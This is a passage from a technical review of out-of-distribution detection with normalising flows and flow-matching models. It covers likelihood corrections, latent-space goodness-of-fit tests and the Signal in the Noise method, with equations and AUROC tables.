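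Kim and Yoon got very different results on the same pair, with AUROCs of 0.800 for ResFlow and 0.974 for Glow. They also used PNG and images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the generative model is one likely reason for the disagreement. A correction that works with one flow may not work with another. Bomatter and colleagues add that some kinds of data have no suitable compressor.

### Refitting the model to each image

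Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, keep a VAE's decoder fixed and optimise the encoder's proposal for each test image, changing it from $q(z\mid x)$ to $\hat q_x(z)$. The score is the resulting increase in the lower bound on the log-likelihood. They expect a small increase for ID images, where the encoder already does well, and a larger one for OOD images, where it does badly.

The gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood is the divergence between the encoder's proposal and the exact distribution $p(z\mid x)$. The true log-likelihood is the same before and after the adjustment, so it cancels:

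$$S_{\mathrm{regret}}(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat q_x(z)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The regret thus measures how much better the encoder could have done on an image, rather than the model's density there. This may protect it from the bias towards simple images, but it fails if the encoder handles a foreign image well, because the regret is then close to zero however strange the image is. A flow computes its likelihood exactly, with no approximate encoder to improve, so applying the idea to one would mean adjusting the flow's own parameters. The method needs no foreign data, but it requires an optimisation for every test image.

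### Disagreement within an ensemble

In *WAIC, but Why?* (2018), Choi and colleagues train several models from different starting points and penalise disagreement between them. For an image $x$, they compute

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where the mean and variance are over the ensemble and a low value means OOD. The name stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a measure from Bayesian statistics. The premise is that the training data pin down the likelihood of ID images but leave the likelihood of foreign images free to vary between models. Choi and colleagues reported an AUROC of 1.000 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

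Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce this with five Glow models. The SVHN images scored at least as high as the CIFAR-10 images, and neither a different optimiser nor early stopping changed the result. Bomatter and colleagues also trained five models to re-test WAIC. It scored 0.332 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the ensemble variance was not consistently higher for SVHN.

They suggest that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow. That could explain their own result, but not the failed replication with Glow. WAIC moved the likelihood's AUROC closer to 0.5 on five of the six pairs in the table, as expected from a penalty that varies between images but carries little information about which dataset they come from.

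The weight of the variance penalty also depends on the units of the log-likelihood. Dividing log-likelihoods by 3,072 to express them per dimension divides their mean by 3,072 but their variance by about 9.4 million, so the score becomes little more than the average log-likelihood.

### Adding noise according to outside features

Kim and Yoon turned their noise experiment on SVHN into a detector by using ResNet-152, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to estimate which images are foreign. They store its features for the ID training images and compute the cosine similarity between the features of a test image and each stored set. If $\lambda$ is the highest similarity, they give the flow

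$$x'=x+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\;((1-\lambda)\alpha)^2 I\big),$$

and use the negative log-likelihood of $x'$ as the OOD score. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall amount of noise. Images unlike any stored image get more noise, which lowers their likelihood. They call the method Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). It requires no further training of the flow, but it does require a feature extractor that separates ID from foreign images.

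A second version discards the test image and gives the flow only the noise $\varepsilon$. The table compares the AUROCs of both versions, with ResFlow as the flow, to those of the similarity $\lambda$ alone.

| Trained on (ID) | Tested against (OOD) | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
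| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |

The flow never receives the image, so it adds no information about it. The ranking is still preserved because the noise level already encodes the classifier's output. A sample of 3,072 noise values determines their standard deviation to within about 1.3%. If the likelihood falls steadily as the noise gets stronger, $\lambda$ can be recovered from it almost exactly, and the AUROC must be close to that of the similarity alone.

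Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy rather than semantic content determines how the flow ranks inputs. Their experiment shows how strongly the likelihood responds to noise. But the good detection scores come from a classifier trained on labelled photographs, so they are not evidence that a corrected likelihood can recognise out-of-distribution images. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats the similarity alone, and it did so on only one of their ten dataset pairs, by 0.0003. When they stopped clipping large values in the classifier's features and changed nothing else, SPEM's AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN fell from 0.936 to 0.847.

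To see whether the likelihood adds anything when the similarity is less informative, they replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that were slightly higher for ID images. These numbers alone had an AUROC of about 0.76. With SVHN as the ID data, SPEM raised the AUROC to between 0.78 and 0.82, so the flow added information. However, the plain likelihood scored at least 0.995 on the same pairs, so adding the noise made detection much worse.

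The method also fails when the extractor is insensitive to a change. In a test on corrupted MNIST digits, SPEM detected fog and added noise almost perfectly, but its AUROC for rotated digits was 0.618, and the similarity alone scored 0.620.

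## Goodness-of-fit testing in latent space: the principle and the first tests

The likelihood reduces an image to one number, and most of the corrections start from that number. A normalising flow also produces the image's latent vector, which has 3,072 values for a CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector can check whether those values look like Gaussian noise without computing the image's density.

### What an exact flow guarantees

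Let $f$ be the flow's map from images to noise. Bomatter and colleagues state the principle behind these tests as an equivalence. If the flow is exact, then

$$f(X)\sim\mathcal N(0,I)\quad\text{if and only if}\quad X\sim P_{\mathrm{ID}}.$$

An exact flow maps ID images to standard Gaussian noise. The converse holds because the flow is invertible. If a foreign source also mapped to standard Gaussian noise, running the flow in reverse would turn that noise into $P_{\mathrm{ID}}$, so the source would not be foreign. This argument does not use the Jacobian term.

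The equivalence applies to distributions, not single images. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, and another source supplies only cats of the same kind. Its latent vectors do not follow the full Gaussian prior, because they fill only the part of the latent space that the flow uses for cats. Yet each vector is an ordinary draw from the prior, and a test that flagged all of them would also flag half the ID images. A test on one latent vector can show at most that it would be an unlikely draw from the prior.

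A flow provides a simple reference distribution for goodness-of-fit tests by mapping images to noise. Most classical tests use the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value at or below each point. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that deep models over images have no formula for this function, and that estimates from samples lose statistical strength exponentially as the dimension grows. In latent space, the function for each coordinate is that of a normal distribution. The mapping does not make out-of-distribution data any more different from in-distribution data, because an invertible map leaves the KL divergence between them unchanged.

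A test can treat the latent vector of one image as a sample of $D$ independent values only because the prior is factorised. It can then check whether the values have the right distribution and whether they are independent of each other.

### The length of the latent vector

The simplest test checks only the length of the latent vector, which should be close to $\sqrt D$. The score is

$$S_{\mathrm{norm}}(x)=\Big|\,\lVert f(x)\rVert-\sqrt D\,\Big|.$$

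Choi and colleagues used the test of latent vector length as a baseline for WAIC, which detected out-of-distribution images much better in their experiments. Their Glow models, trained on CIFAR-10, should have mapped CIFAR-10 images to latent vectors with lengths near 55.4. Instead, the average lengths for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA all fell between 42 and 54, so even the in-distribution images did not have the length expected under the prior.

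An error like this can reverse the ranking. If ID lengths cluster around 50 and foreign lengths around 54, the foreign images are closer to 55.4 and get the lower score. *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (2021) distinguishes between whether an input came from the model and whether it came from the data distribution, which the norm test conflates. To test the latter, it recommends a two-sided test on the length itself. In the example, this test would compare each image with the ID lengths around 50 and flag a length of 54 if few ID images had lengths that large.

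Even with an exact flow, many strange vectors have a normal length. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the first two coordinates are a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, and all later coordinates repeat them:

$$T_1^2+T_2^2=2,\qquad T_j=T_{j-2}\ \text{ for } j>2.$$

For even $D$, the average squared coordinate is exactly 1, so the length is $\sqrt D$. The norm test gives this vector the best possible score, although two numbers determine all 3,072 coordinates.

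Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty*, give the vector $[\sqrt5,0,0,0,0]$ as another example. Its length is typical for five dimensions, but all of it comes from one coordinate. A value of $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ is not especially rare for a standard Gaussian, so the vector is only mildly unusual in five dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the same construction puts a value of 55.4 in one coordinate, which would never occur in practice.

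A histogram of the coordinates would detect both vectors, but it can't detect every failure. For example, sorting the coordinates of an ordinary noise vector from smallest to largest changes neither its length nor its histogram. Only a test that depends on the order of the coordinates can detect the change.

### Testing for white noise

Wang and colleagues suspected that latent tests had done badly because they require the model to turn images into fully independent values, which may take a far more accurate model than generating convincing pictures does. They therefore tested only for white noise, a sequence with zero mean, constant variance and no correlation between its elements. Independent Gaussian values meet this condition, but so do many sequences whose elements depend on each other in other ways.

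They constructed the sequence in two ways. One uses the prediction errors of an autoregressive model such as PixelCNN++. If the model predicts each pixel value $x_t$ from the earlier values $x_{<t}$, the scaled error, or residual, is

$$R_t=\frac{x_t-\mathbb E[x_t\mid x_{<t}]}{\sigma_t},$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the error at that position over ID images. For an exact model and ID images, the error at $t$ averages zero whatever the earlier pixels were. Statisticians call this a martingale difference sequence. Earlier errors depend only on earlier pixels, so they cannot correlate with the error at $t$. The test mainly needs accurate average predictions, which are easier to learn than an entire density.

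The other construction needs no deep network. It fits a multivariate Gaussian to the training images, factors the covariance matrix as $\Sigma=LL^\top$ with $L$ lower triangular, and computes

$$W=L^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

This step is called whitening because it makes the values of $W$ uncorrelated over ID images, each with variance 1. $W$ is also the latent vector of a linear flow that maps the fitted Gaussian to standard noise. Wang and colleagues also whitened a VAE's image reconstruction errors.

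For either sequence, written $T_1,\dots,T_d$, they estimated the correlation between values $l$ places apart and combined the estimates in the Box–Pierce statistic, a standard tool for time series:

$$\hat\rho_l=\frac1{d-l}\sum_{t=1}^{d-l}T_t\,T_{t+l},\qquad Q_{\mathrm{BP}}=d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}.$$

A large $Q_{\mathrm{BP}}$ suggests a foreign image. If the values are independent Gaussian draws, each term $d\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$ averages about 1, and $Q_{\mathrm{BP}}$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $L$ degrees of freedom. In the circle example, the correlation at lag 2 is perfect, so the statistic is very large.

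Wang and colleagues used only lags that are multiples of 96, up to a maximum of 1,200, which gives 12 lags. They stored each image row by row with the three colour values of a pixel together, so moving down one row in a 32-pixel-wide image means moving $3\times32=96$ places along the sequence. If a foreign image has a correlation of 0.1 at just one of these lags, the statistic increases by about $3{,}072\times0.1^2\approx31$. With 12 lags, the random variation of the statistic has a standard deviation of about 4.9, so the increase is obvious. With all 1,200 lags, the standard deviation is about 49, and the same increase is too small to distinguish from random variation.

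The choice relies on the foreign inputs being images, whose neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A model trained on other images predicts some of this structure badly. It may predict several neighbouring pixels too dark along an edge it failed to predict, for example, so that their errors have the same sign. The products of these errors are then positive and add up instead of cancelling.

Wang and colleagues checked this by displaying the residuals as images. Faces were easier to recognise in the residuals of a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 than in those of one trained on CelebA, while the windows and frames of vehicles were easier to recognise in those of the CelebA model. For SVHN images under the CIFAR-10 model, the average correlations peaked at multiples of 96. The residuals of ID images also had some structure because the models were imperfect, but this had little effect on the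 statistic because simple correlations between pixels are easy to learn.

The log-likelihood of the fitted Gaussian is $-\tfrac12\lVert W\rVert^2$ plus a constant, so it depends only on the length of the whitened version $W$. The white-noise test instead uses how the values of $W$ are arranged. With the same Gaussian, the test ranked SVHN correctly, whereas the likelihood ranked it the wrong way round. The test was less successful on out-of-distribution images with similar textures.

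### Comparing groups along random directions

A test given several images from the same source can also compare them with each other. *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jiang, Sun and Yu, 2022) illustrates the benefit using two Gaussian distributions in the plane. They have the same centre and variances, but the correlation between the coordinates is 0.5 in one and $-0.5$ in the other. Most points from either distribution would also be plausible samples from the other, and the likelihood of single points has an AUROC of only 0.57. The paper's test reached 0.67 with groups of 10 points and 0.97 with groups of 100.

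Goodness-of-fit tests are difficult to apply to a group of latent vectors because the vectors have thousands of dimensions and the group is small. An earlier latent test compared the group's mean and covariance with those of the prior. The covariance matrix of 10 vectors in 3,072 dimensions has no inverse, which makes the score infinite, so Jiang and colleagues had to use only the mean when they re-ran the test.

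Their own test reduces each vector to a single number at a time. It picks a random direction $w$ of length 1 and projects every latent vector onto it. If the vectors come from the prior, the projections $w^\top z$ are draws from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. The test then computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

$$\mathrm{KS}=\sup_s\big|F_m(s)-\Phi(s)\big|,$$

where $F_m(s)$ is the share of the $m$ projected values that are at most $s$, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The score is the average distance over many directions, 50 for RealNVP and 100 or 200 for Glow.

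A 2007 theorem by Cuesta-Albertos and others justifies the projections. If two distributions differ, and their moments do not grow too fast, a randomly chosen direction almost surely gives them different projections. For two coordinates with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the projections onto the axes look standard, but those onto the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ have variance 0.2.

The size of the difference does not follow from the theorem. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction typically has a component of about 0.018 along any given coordinate. A shift of 5 in one coordinate therefore moves a typical projection by only 0.09, which is too small to detect with a group of 10. Differences spread over many coordinates are easier to detect.

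This one-sample test assumes that the flow maps ID images to the prior. For flows that do this imperfectly, Jiang and colleagues also built a two-sample test that replaces $\Phi$ with the distribution of the projected training images. The table gives some of their AUROCs. LSUN contains photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens.

| Trained on (ID) | Tested against (OOD) | Flow | One-sample, groups of 5 | Two-sample, groups of 5 | One-sample, groups of 10 | Two-sample, groups of 10 |
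|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | RealNVP | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Glow | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | RealNVP | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Glow | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | RealNVP | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | Glow | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | RealNVP | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
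| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Glow | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | RealNVP | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | Glow | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

With Glow, the one-sample test often ranked in-distribution and OOD images in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues explain that an imperfect flow can map OOD images closer to the prior than in-distribution images. Larger groups then make the result worse, because they reduce the random variation around a ranking that is already reversed. The two-sample test does not have this problem, because it uses the latent representations of the training images as its reference instead of the prior. Its AUROC for groups of 5 and 10 was at least 0.58 across all 17 dataset pairs and both flows.

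The two-sample test was not always the most sensitive. It scored 0.93 with a RealNVP trained on SVHN and tested on groups of 5 CIFAR-10 images, while the group typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues scored 1.00. But when Jiang and colleagues trained the flow on CIFAR-100 and tested it on CelebA, the typicality test scored only 0.42 and the two-sample test scored 0.74.

The comparison gives the two-sample test an advantage, because Jiang and colleagues chose the length of training that produced its best detection results. That choice presumably required out-of-distribution images, which a user may not have. For Glow on CIFAR-10, they chose two passes through the training data, so the test's strong results with Glow come from a barely trained model.

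LSUN was difficult for both versions. Jiang and colleagues found that its average pixel values and variances are close to CIFAR-10's, while SVHN's variances are clearly different. With RealNVP and groups of 100 images, the two-sample test reached 1.00 on LSUN, so the difference is detectable but small.

The two-sample test can also run directly on pixels, and comparing those results with the latent-space results shows how much the flow contributes. For groups of 10 with SVHN as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, the AUROC was 0.62 on pixels and 0.98 in RealNVP's latent space. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, it was 0.96 on pixels and 0.93 in latent space. The flow can therefore make a difference between datasets easier or harder for this test to detect.

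To judge a single image, Jiang and colleagues rotated, cropped and recoloured it to make 10 or 40 versions, which they treated as a group. With 40 versions, the one-sample test scored 0.85 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but 0.57 against CelebA and 0.46 against LSUN. Even if the original image is drawn from $P_{\mathrm{ID}}$, its altered versions are not independent draws from $P_{\mathrm{ID}}$, so they may not map to independent Gaussian vectors.

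### Better images, worse detection

A model that generates better images can be a worse detector in latent space, as well as with the likelihood. Jiang and colleagues compared a small and a large Glow, both trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on groups of 10 SVHN images. The large model generated visibly better images, but its AUROC with the two-sample test was 0.95, compared with 0.99 for the small one. The gap was wider for RealNVP trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, where a model with one block scored 0.99 and one with 16 blocks scored 0.88, although the smaller model generated blurrier faces.

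Longer training raised the AUROC of the RealNVP with 16 blocks from 0.78 after 10 passes through the data to 0.88 after 200, but lowered that of the large Glow from 0.96 after 5 passes to 0.84 after 200.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that a worse model moves both ID and foreign latent vectors away from the prior, but may also move them further apart. This can help even the one-sample test if the foreign vectors move further from the prior than the ID ones. Such an effect is consistent with the principle for exact flows, under which foreign data will not map to Gaussian noise, but its distance from that noise need not grow as the flow improves.

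### Testing the flow as well as the input

If a latent vector fails a goodness-of-fit test, either the input is out of distribution or the flow is inaccurate. *Making Generative Models Know What They Don't Know via Hypothesis Testing* (Kurscheidt and Vergari, ICML 2026) uses latent-space statistics to examine both possibilities.

The flow is tested on held-out in-distribution (ID) images using p-values. A p-value is the probability that true Gaussian noise would give a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. If the flow is exact, the p-values of these images are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them fall below 0.05. If 30% do, the flow must be inexact, because the images are known to be ID.

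With enough data, however, such a test will reject any trained flow. *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models* (2026) demonstrates this using a Gaussian model fitted to samples from a standard Gaussian. The model has the right form, but its estimated mean and standard deviation are slightly wrong. With 1,000 training samples, the error in the mean is typically about 0.03. A test on 100,000 new samples can measure the mean to within about 0.003, so it easily rejects the model. The paper proposes testing instead whether the data are compatible with the model within its statistical uncertainty, meaning the spread of fits that different training samples and runs would produce.

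*Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (2026) also uses one test for both purposes. Its flow is meant to produce latent values that follow a prescribed pattern over time. During training, a multivariate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the flow has learned this pattern, and afterwards the same test flags series that violate it. The threshold depends on the sample size rather than on held-out data, so a poorly fitted flow could cause many false alarms.

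For single inputs, Kurscheidt and Vergari recalibrate the test statistic. Recalibration usually means comparing a statistic with its values on held-out ID data instead of its theoretical distribution. Suppose an image has a p-value of 0.001 under the theoretical distribution, but 12% of held-out ID images have a p-value at least as low. Its recalibrated p-value is then 0.12, which is too high to flag the image as OOD.

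This recalibration corrects the false-positive rate but does not change how the inputs are ranked, so the AUROC stays the same. It could not have raised the one-sample test's AUROC of 0.01 on the Glow trained on SVHN. Kurscheidt and Vergari therefore recommend their recalibrated p-values only when the flow fits the data well enough.

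## Signal in the Noise: testing one image against Gaussian noise

In May 2026, Bomatter and colleagues proposed Signal in the Noise (SITN), a latent-space test that works on a single image. Wang and colleagues' earlier test also worked on single images, but it checked only for white noise. SITN tests for correlation between the latent values and also checks whether they follow a Gaussian distribution.

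### The procedure

1. Train a flow-matching CNF on ID images, without labels. For CIFAR-10, Bomatter and colleagues used 45,000 images for training and held back 5,000 for validation.
2. Run the flow backwards from a test image to its latent vector. A numerical solver follows the velocity field from time 1 to time 0. No randomness enters, so each image has exactly one latent vector.
3. Compute two statistics from the vector's coordinates. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far their distribution is from a standard Gaussian. The coefficient of variation of their power spectrum measures how strongly they are correlated with one another.
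4. Convert each statistic to a quantile, which is the share of held-out ID images whose value is no larger.
5. Take the larger of the two quantiles as the OOD score.

Suppose a test image has a higher Anderson–Darling statistic than 97% of the validation images and a higher coefficient of variation than 60% of them. Its score is 0.97. In symbols,

$$S_{\mathrm{SITN}}=\max\big(\hat F_{\mathrm{AD}}(S_{\mathrm{AD}}),\;\hat F_{\mathrm{CV}}(S_{\mathrm{CV}})\big),$$

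where $\hat F_{\mathrm{AD}}$ and $\hat F_{\mathrm{CV}}$ are the functions that convert each statistic to its quantile. One unusual statistic is enough for a high score. An ID image has two chances to look unusual, so more than 5% of ID images will usually score above 0.95, and setting a threshold takes a further calibration step.

No stage of the procedure uses foreign images. Bomatter and colleagues kept the network weights that had the lowest loss on ID validation images, whereas Jiang and colleagues chose the length of training that gave the best detection results. SITN leaves out the change-of-volume term of the likelihood because it needs only the latent vector.

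### The Anderson–Darling statistic

Sort the $D$ coordinates of the latent vector from smallest to largest and call them $Z_{(1)},\dots,Z_{(D)}$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the statistic is

$$S_{\mathrm{AD}}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi\big(Z_{(i)}\big)+\ln\big(1-\Phi(Z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

An equivalent formula shows more clearly what it measures:

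$$S_{\mathrm{AD}}=D\int\frac{\big(F_D(s)-\Phi(s)\big)^2}{\Phi(s)\,\big(1-\Phi(s)\big)}\,\varphi(s)\,ds.$$

Here $F_D(s)$ is the share of coordinates that are at most $s$, and $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density. The numerator is the squared gap between the observed and the expected share. In the tails both shares are close to 0 or 1, so the gap is small. The denominator is small there too, and dividing by it stops the middle of the distribution from dominating the result. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance that Jiang and colleagues used lacks this correction and is less sensitive in the tails.

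For independent standard Gaussian values, the squared gap at any $s$ averages $\Phi(s)(1-\Phi(s))/D$. This average cancels the denominator and the factor $D$, so the statistic averages exactly 1. It exceeds 2.49 in about 5% of noise vectors and 3.86 in about 1%.

### The power spectrum

Sorting discards the order of the coordinates, so the Anderson–Darling statistic cannot detect a pattern in how they are arranged. For this, Bomatter and colleagues use the discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves of different frequencies. The power at frequency $k$ measures the strength of that wave:

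$$\mathrm{PSD}(k)=\frac1D\left|\sum_{j=1}^{D}Z_j\,e^{-2\pi i jk/D}\right|^2.$$

The statistic is the standard deviation of these $D$ powers divided by their mean:

$$S_{\mathrm{CV}}=\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{PSD}}}{\mu_{\mathrm{PSD}}}.$$

For Gaussian white noise the ratio should be 1, because the power follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. At each frequency, the real and imaginary parts of the transform are independent Gaussian values with the same variance, and the power is proportional to the sum of their squares. *A simple test for periodic signals in red noise* (Vaughan, 2004) explains this result for the analysis of X-rays from galaxies. The result doesn't hold at two frequencies, where the transform has no imaginary part, but two values out of 3,072 have little effect on the ratio. A repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies, which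 raises the standard deviation and pushes the ratio above 1.

The spectrum of a real-valued sequence is symmetric, so only about 1,536 of the 3,072 powers are distinct. *Discrete Fourier Transform Approximations Based on the Cooley-Tukey Radix-2 Algorithm* (2024) includes a theorem that these powers are independent for Gaussian white noise. For a single noise vector, $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ therefore varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{1536}\approx0.026$.

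The statistic is closely related to the Box–Pierce statistic of Wang and colleagues. Let $\hat\rho_l$ be the correlation between values $l$ places apart, counting from the end of the sequence back to its start. Then

$$S_{\mathrm{CV}}^2=\sum_{l=1}^{D-1}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}.$$

Apart from the wrapping and a factor of $D$, this is the Box–Pierce statistic with every possible lag included. Bomatter and colleagues prefer it because it doesn't require choosing a maximum lag. But including every lag adds random variation. A correlation of 0.1 at one lag, which Wang and colleagues' test easily detects, raises $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ only to about 1.02, within the normal variation of white noise. SITN is much better at detecting patterns that repeat across the whole vector, because these create correlations at many lags.

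Bomatter and colleagues write the spectrum with a single index and do not specify how they order the pixels and colour channels. The order matters because it determines which values are neighbours in the sequence.

### Two worked examples

Take a latent vector of 3,072 independent Gaussian values with variance 0.81 instead of 1. This is the narrower Gaussian from the earlier examples, whose samples get higher likelihoods than ID samples. The observed share of coordinates below $s$ is now close to $\Phi(s/0.9)$. It differs from $\Phi(s)$ by at most about 0.025, near $s=\pm1$. Integrating the squared gap gives

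$$\mathbb E[S_{\mathrm{AD}}]\approx 8.6+0.9=9.5,$$

where 8.6 comes from the wrong variance and 0.9 from random variation. Only about one standard Gaussian noise vector in 40,000 has a statistic this large. The coefficient of variation doesn't change at all, because multiplying every coordinate by 0.9 multiplies every power by 0.81 and leaves the ratio of standard deviation to mean as it was.

The length of this vector is even stronger evidence against the prior. The Anderson–Darling statistic is somewhat less sensitive to changes in scale, but it can detect other changes, such as a distribution with the right variance but the wrong shape.

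Suppose we arrange a noise vector as a 32 by 32 image with three colour channels and add a faint checkerboard, raising coordinates on the black squares by 0.2 and lowering those on the white squares by 0.2. We also reduce the variance of the noise to 0.96, so that the average squared coordinate is still 1, with the checkerboard contributing 4% of it. The length of the vector and the distribution of its values barely change, and the Anderson–Darling statistic still averages about 1.

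The power spectrum changes a great deal because the checkerboard is a single wave, with the highest possible frequency in both directions, when we transform each colour channel as a two-dimensional image. It adds $0.04\times1{,}024\approx41$ to one power in each channel, while the other powers average 0.96. These three large values raise $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ to about 1.6, more than 20 standard deviations above its expected value for noise. Transforming all the values as one long sequence, row by row and channel by channel, spreads the pattern over several frequencies but gives nearly the same result. With shifts of 0.1 instead of 0.2, $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ averages only about 1.06, and the checkerboard becomes hard to detect.

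When Bomatter and colleagues displayed latent vectors as images, they found strong checkerboard-like patterns in the latent vectors of the foreign images with the highest coefficients of variation.

Both examples assume an exact flow. If the flow is inexact, the values for validation images, which SITN uses for comparison, may differ from the theoretical values.

### Results on six dataset pairs

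Bomatter and colleagues trained separate flows on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, and tested each flow against the other two datasets. SITN, the likelihood, the two-sided test and DoSE all used the same trained flows.

Bomatter and colleagues shrank the CelebA photographs instead of enlarging the other images, because enlarging would have blurred those images and a detector could then succeed by recognising the blur. In an experiment they cite, DiffPath, a detector based on a diffusion model, had an AUROC of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 when they shrank the CelebA images.

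The table gives the AUROCs for the six pairs.

| Trained on (ID) | Tested against (OOD) | Likelihood | Two-sided test | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
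| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |
| Average | | 0.581 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.916 |

SITN has the best result on five of the six pairs. On the sixth, SVHN against CelebA, the likelihood and DoSE are slightly better, although every method is close to perfect. The two pairs with SVHN as the ID data leave little room for improvement, so SITN's advantage comes from the other four. It also beats WAIC and the correction that subtracts compressed size on all six pairs.

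SITN never has an AUROC below 0.5, unlike the other methods. The corrections reviewed earlier often improved results on one pair of datasets but worsened them on another, which SITN mostly avoids. But its lowest AUROC, 0.671 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, is poor. In about a third of random pairs of one image from each dataset, SITN rates the face as more typical of the training data than the CIFAR-10 photograph.

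Bomatter and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals by resampling the test images 10,000 times. The intervals are all narrow, such as 0.943 to 0.949 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but they don't account for variation between training runs, since each SITN result comes from a single flow.

The detector's AUROC shows that it ranks SVHN house numbers against CIFAR-10 photographs well overall, but hardly any house numbers get the maximum score of 1. An image gets that score only if at least one of its statistics is as large as the largest value among the CIFAR-10 validation images. Only 18 images in the test did. Even if all 18 were house numbers, an operator who flagged only scores of 1 would miss more than 99.9% of the 26,032 house numbers.

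The two-sided test and DoSE did worse at this end of the ranking. Most of their 150 highest-scoring images were CIFAR-10 photographs, as was the case for the likelihood. All but a few of the 150 images with the highest SITN scores were house numbers.

### Rivals outside the comparison

All the baselines depend on the likelihood, so the results don't show how SITN compares with newer detectors that use diffusion models in other ways. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) lists several of these. DiffPath measures the shape of the path between an image and noise, and others use the curvature of the learned density or the model's uncertainty about the clean image behind a noisy one.

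Bomatter and colleagues note that DiffPath and SITN rely on opposite behaviour. DiffPath is based on the assumption that a diffusion model maps even out-of-distribution images approximately to the noise prior, so that only the path from image to noise distinguishes them. SITN works only if the latent vectors of such images differ detectably from noise. Both assumptions could hold, because the two methods use different models.

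Many diffusion-based detectors add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and use the reconstruction error as the OOD score. Javid and colleagues show that this score can fail for much the same reason as the likelihood. They split the difference in average error between OOD and ID images into two terms. One measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The other compares how hard the two are to denoise and can have either sign. If OOD images are easy enough to denoise, even a perfect model reconstructs them better than ID images. Their detector, DUO, therefore also measures how strongly the network's intermediate features respond to small changes in the input. They report an average AUROC about 6 percentage points above the strongest baseline on 12 dataset pairs.

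### The statistics matter more than how SITN combines them

SITN differs from DoSE in its statistics and in how it combines them. Bomatter and colleagues measured how much each difference contributes with an ablation, changing one component at a time. They kept SITN's two statistics but combined them using DoSE's density estimates. The table gives AUROCs for the flow trained on CIFAR-10, with every method fitted to the training images.

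| Statistics | How they are combined | Against SVHN | Against CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and its two terms (DoSE) | Density estimates | 0.802 | 0.432 |
| Anderson–Darling and power spectrum | Density estimates | 0.913 | 0.617 |
| Anderson–Darling and power spectrum (SITN) | Larger quantile | 0.948 | 0.672 |

Changing the statistics accounts for about three quarters of the improvement on both datasets. Fitting SITN to the validation images instead gives almost the same results, 0.946 and 0.671. The two-sided test and DoSE also change little when fitted to validation images, gaining about 0.01 against SVHN and losing slightly against CelebA.

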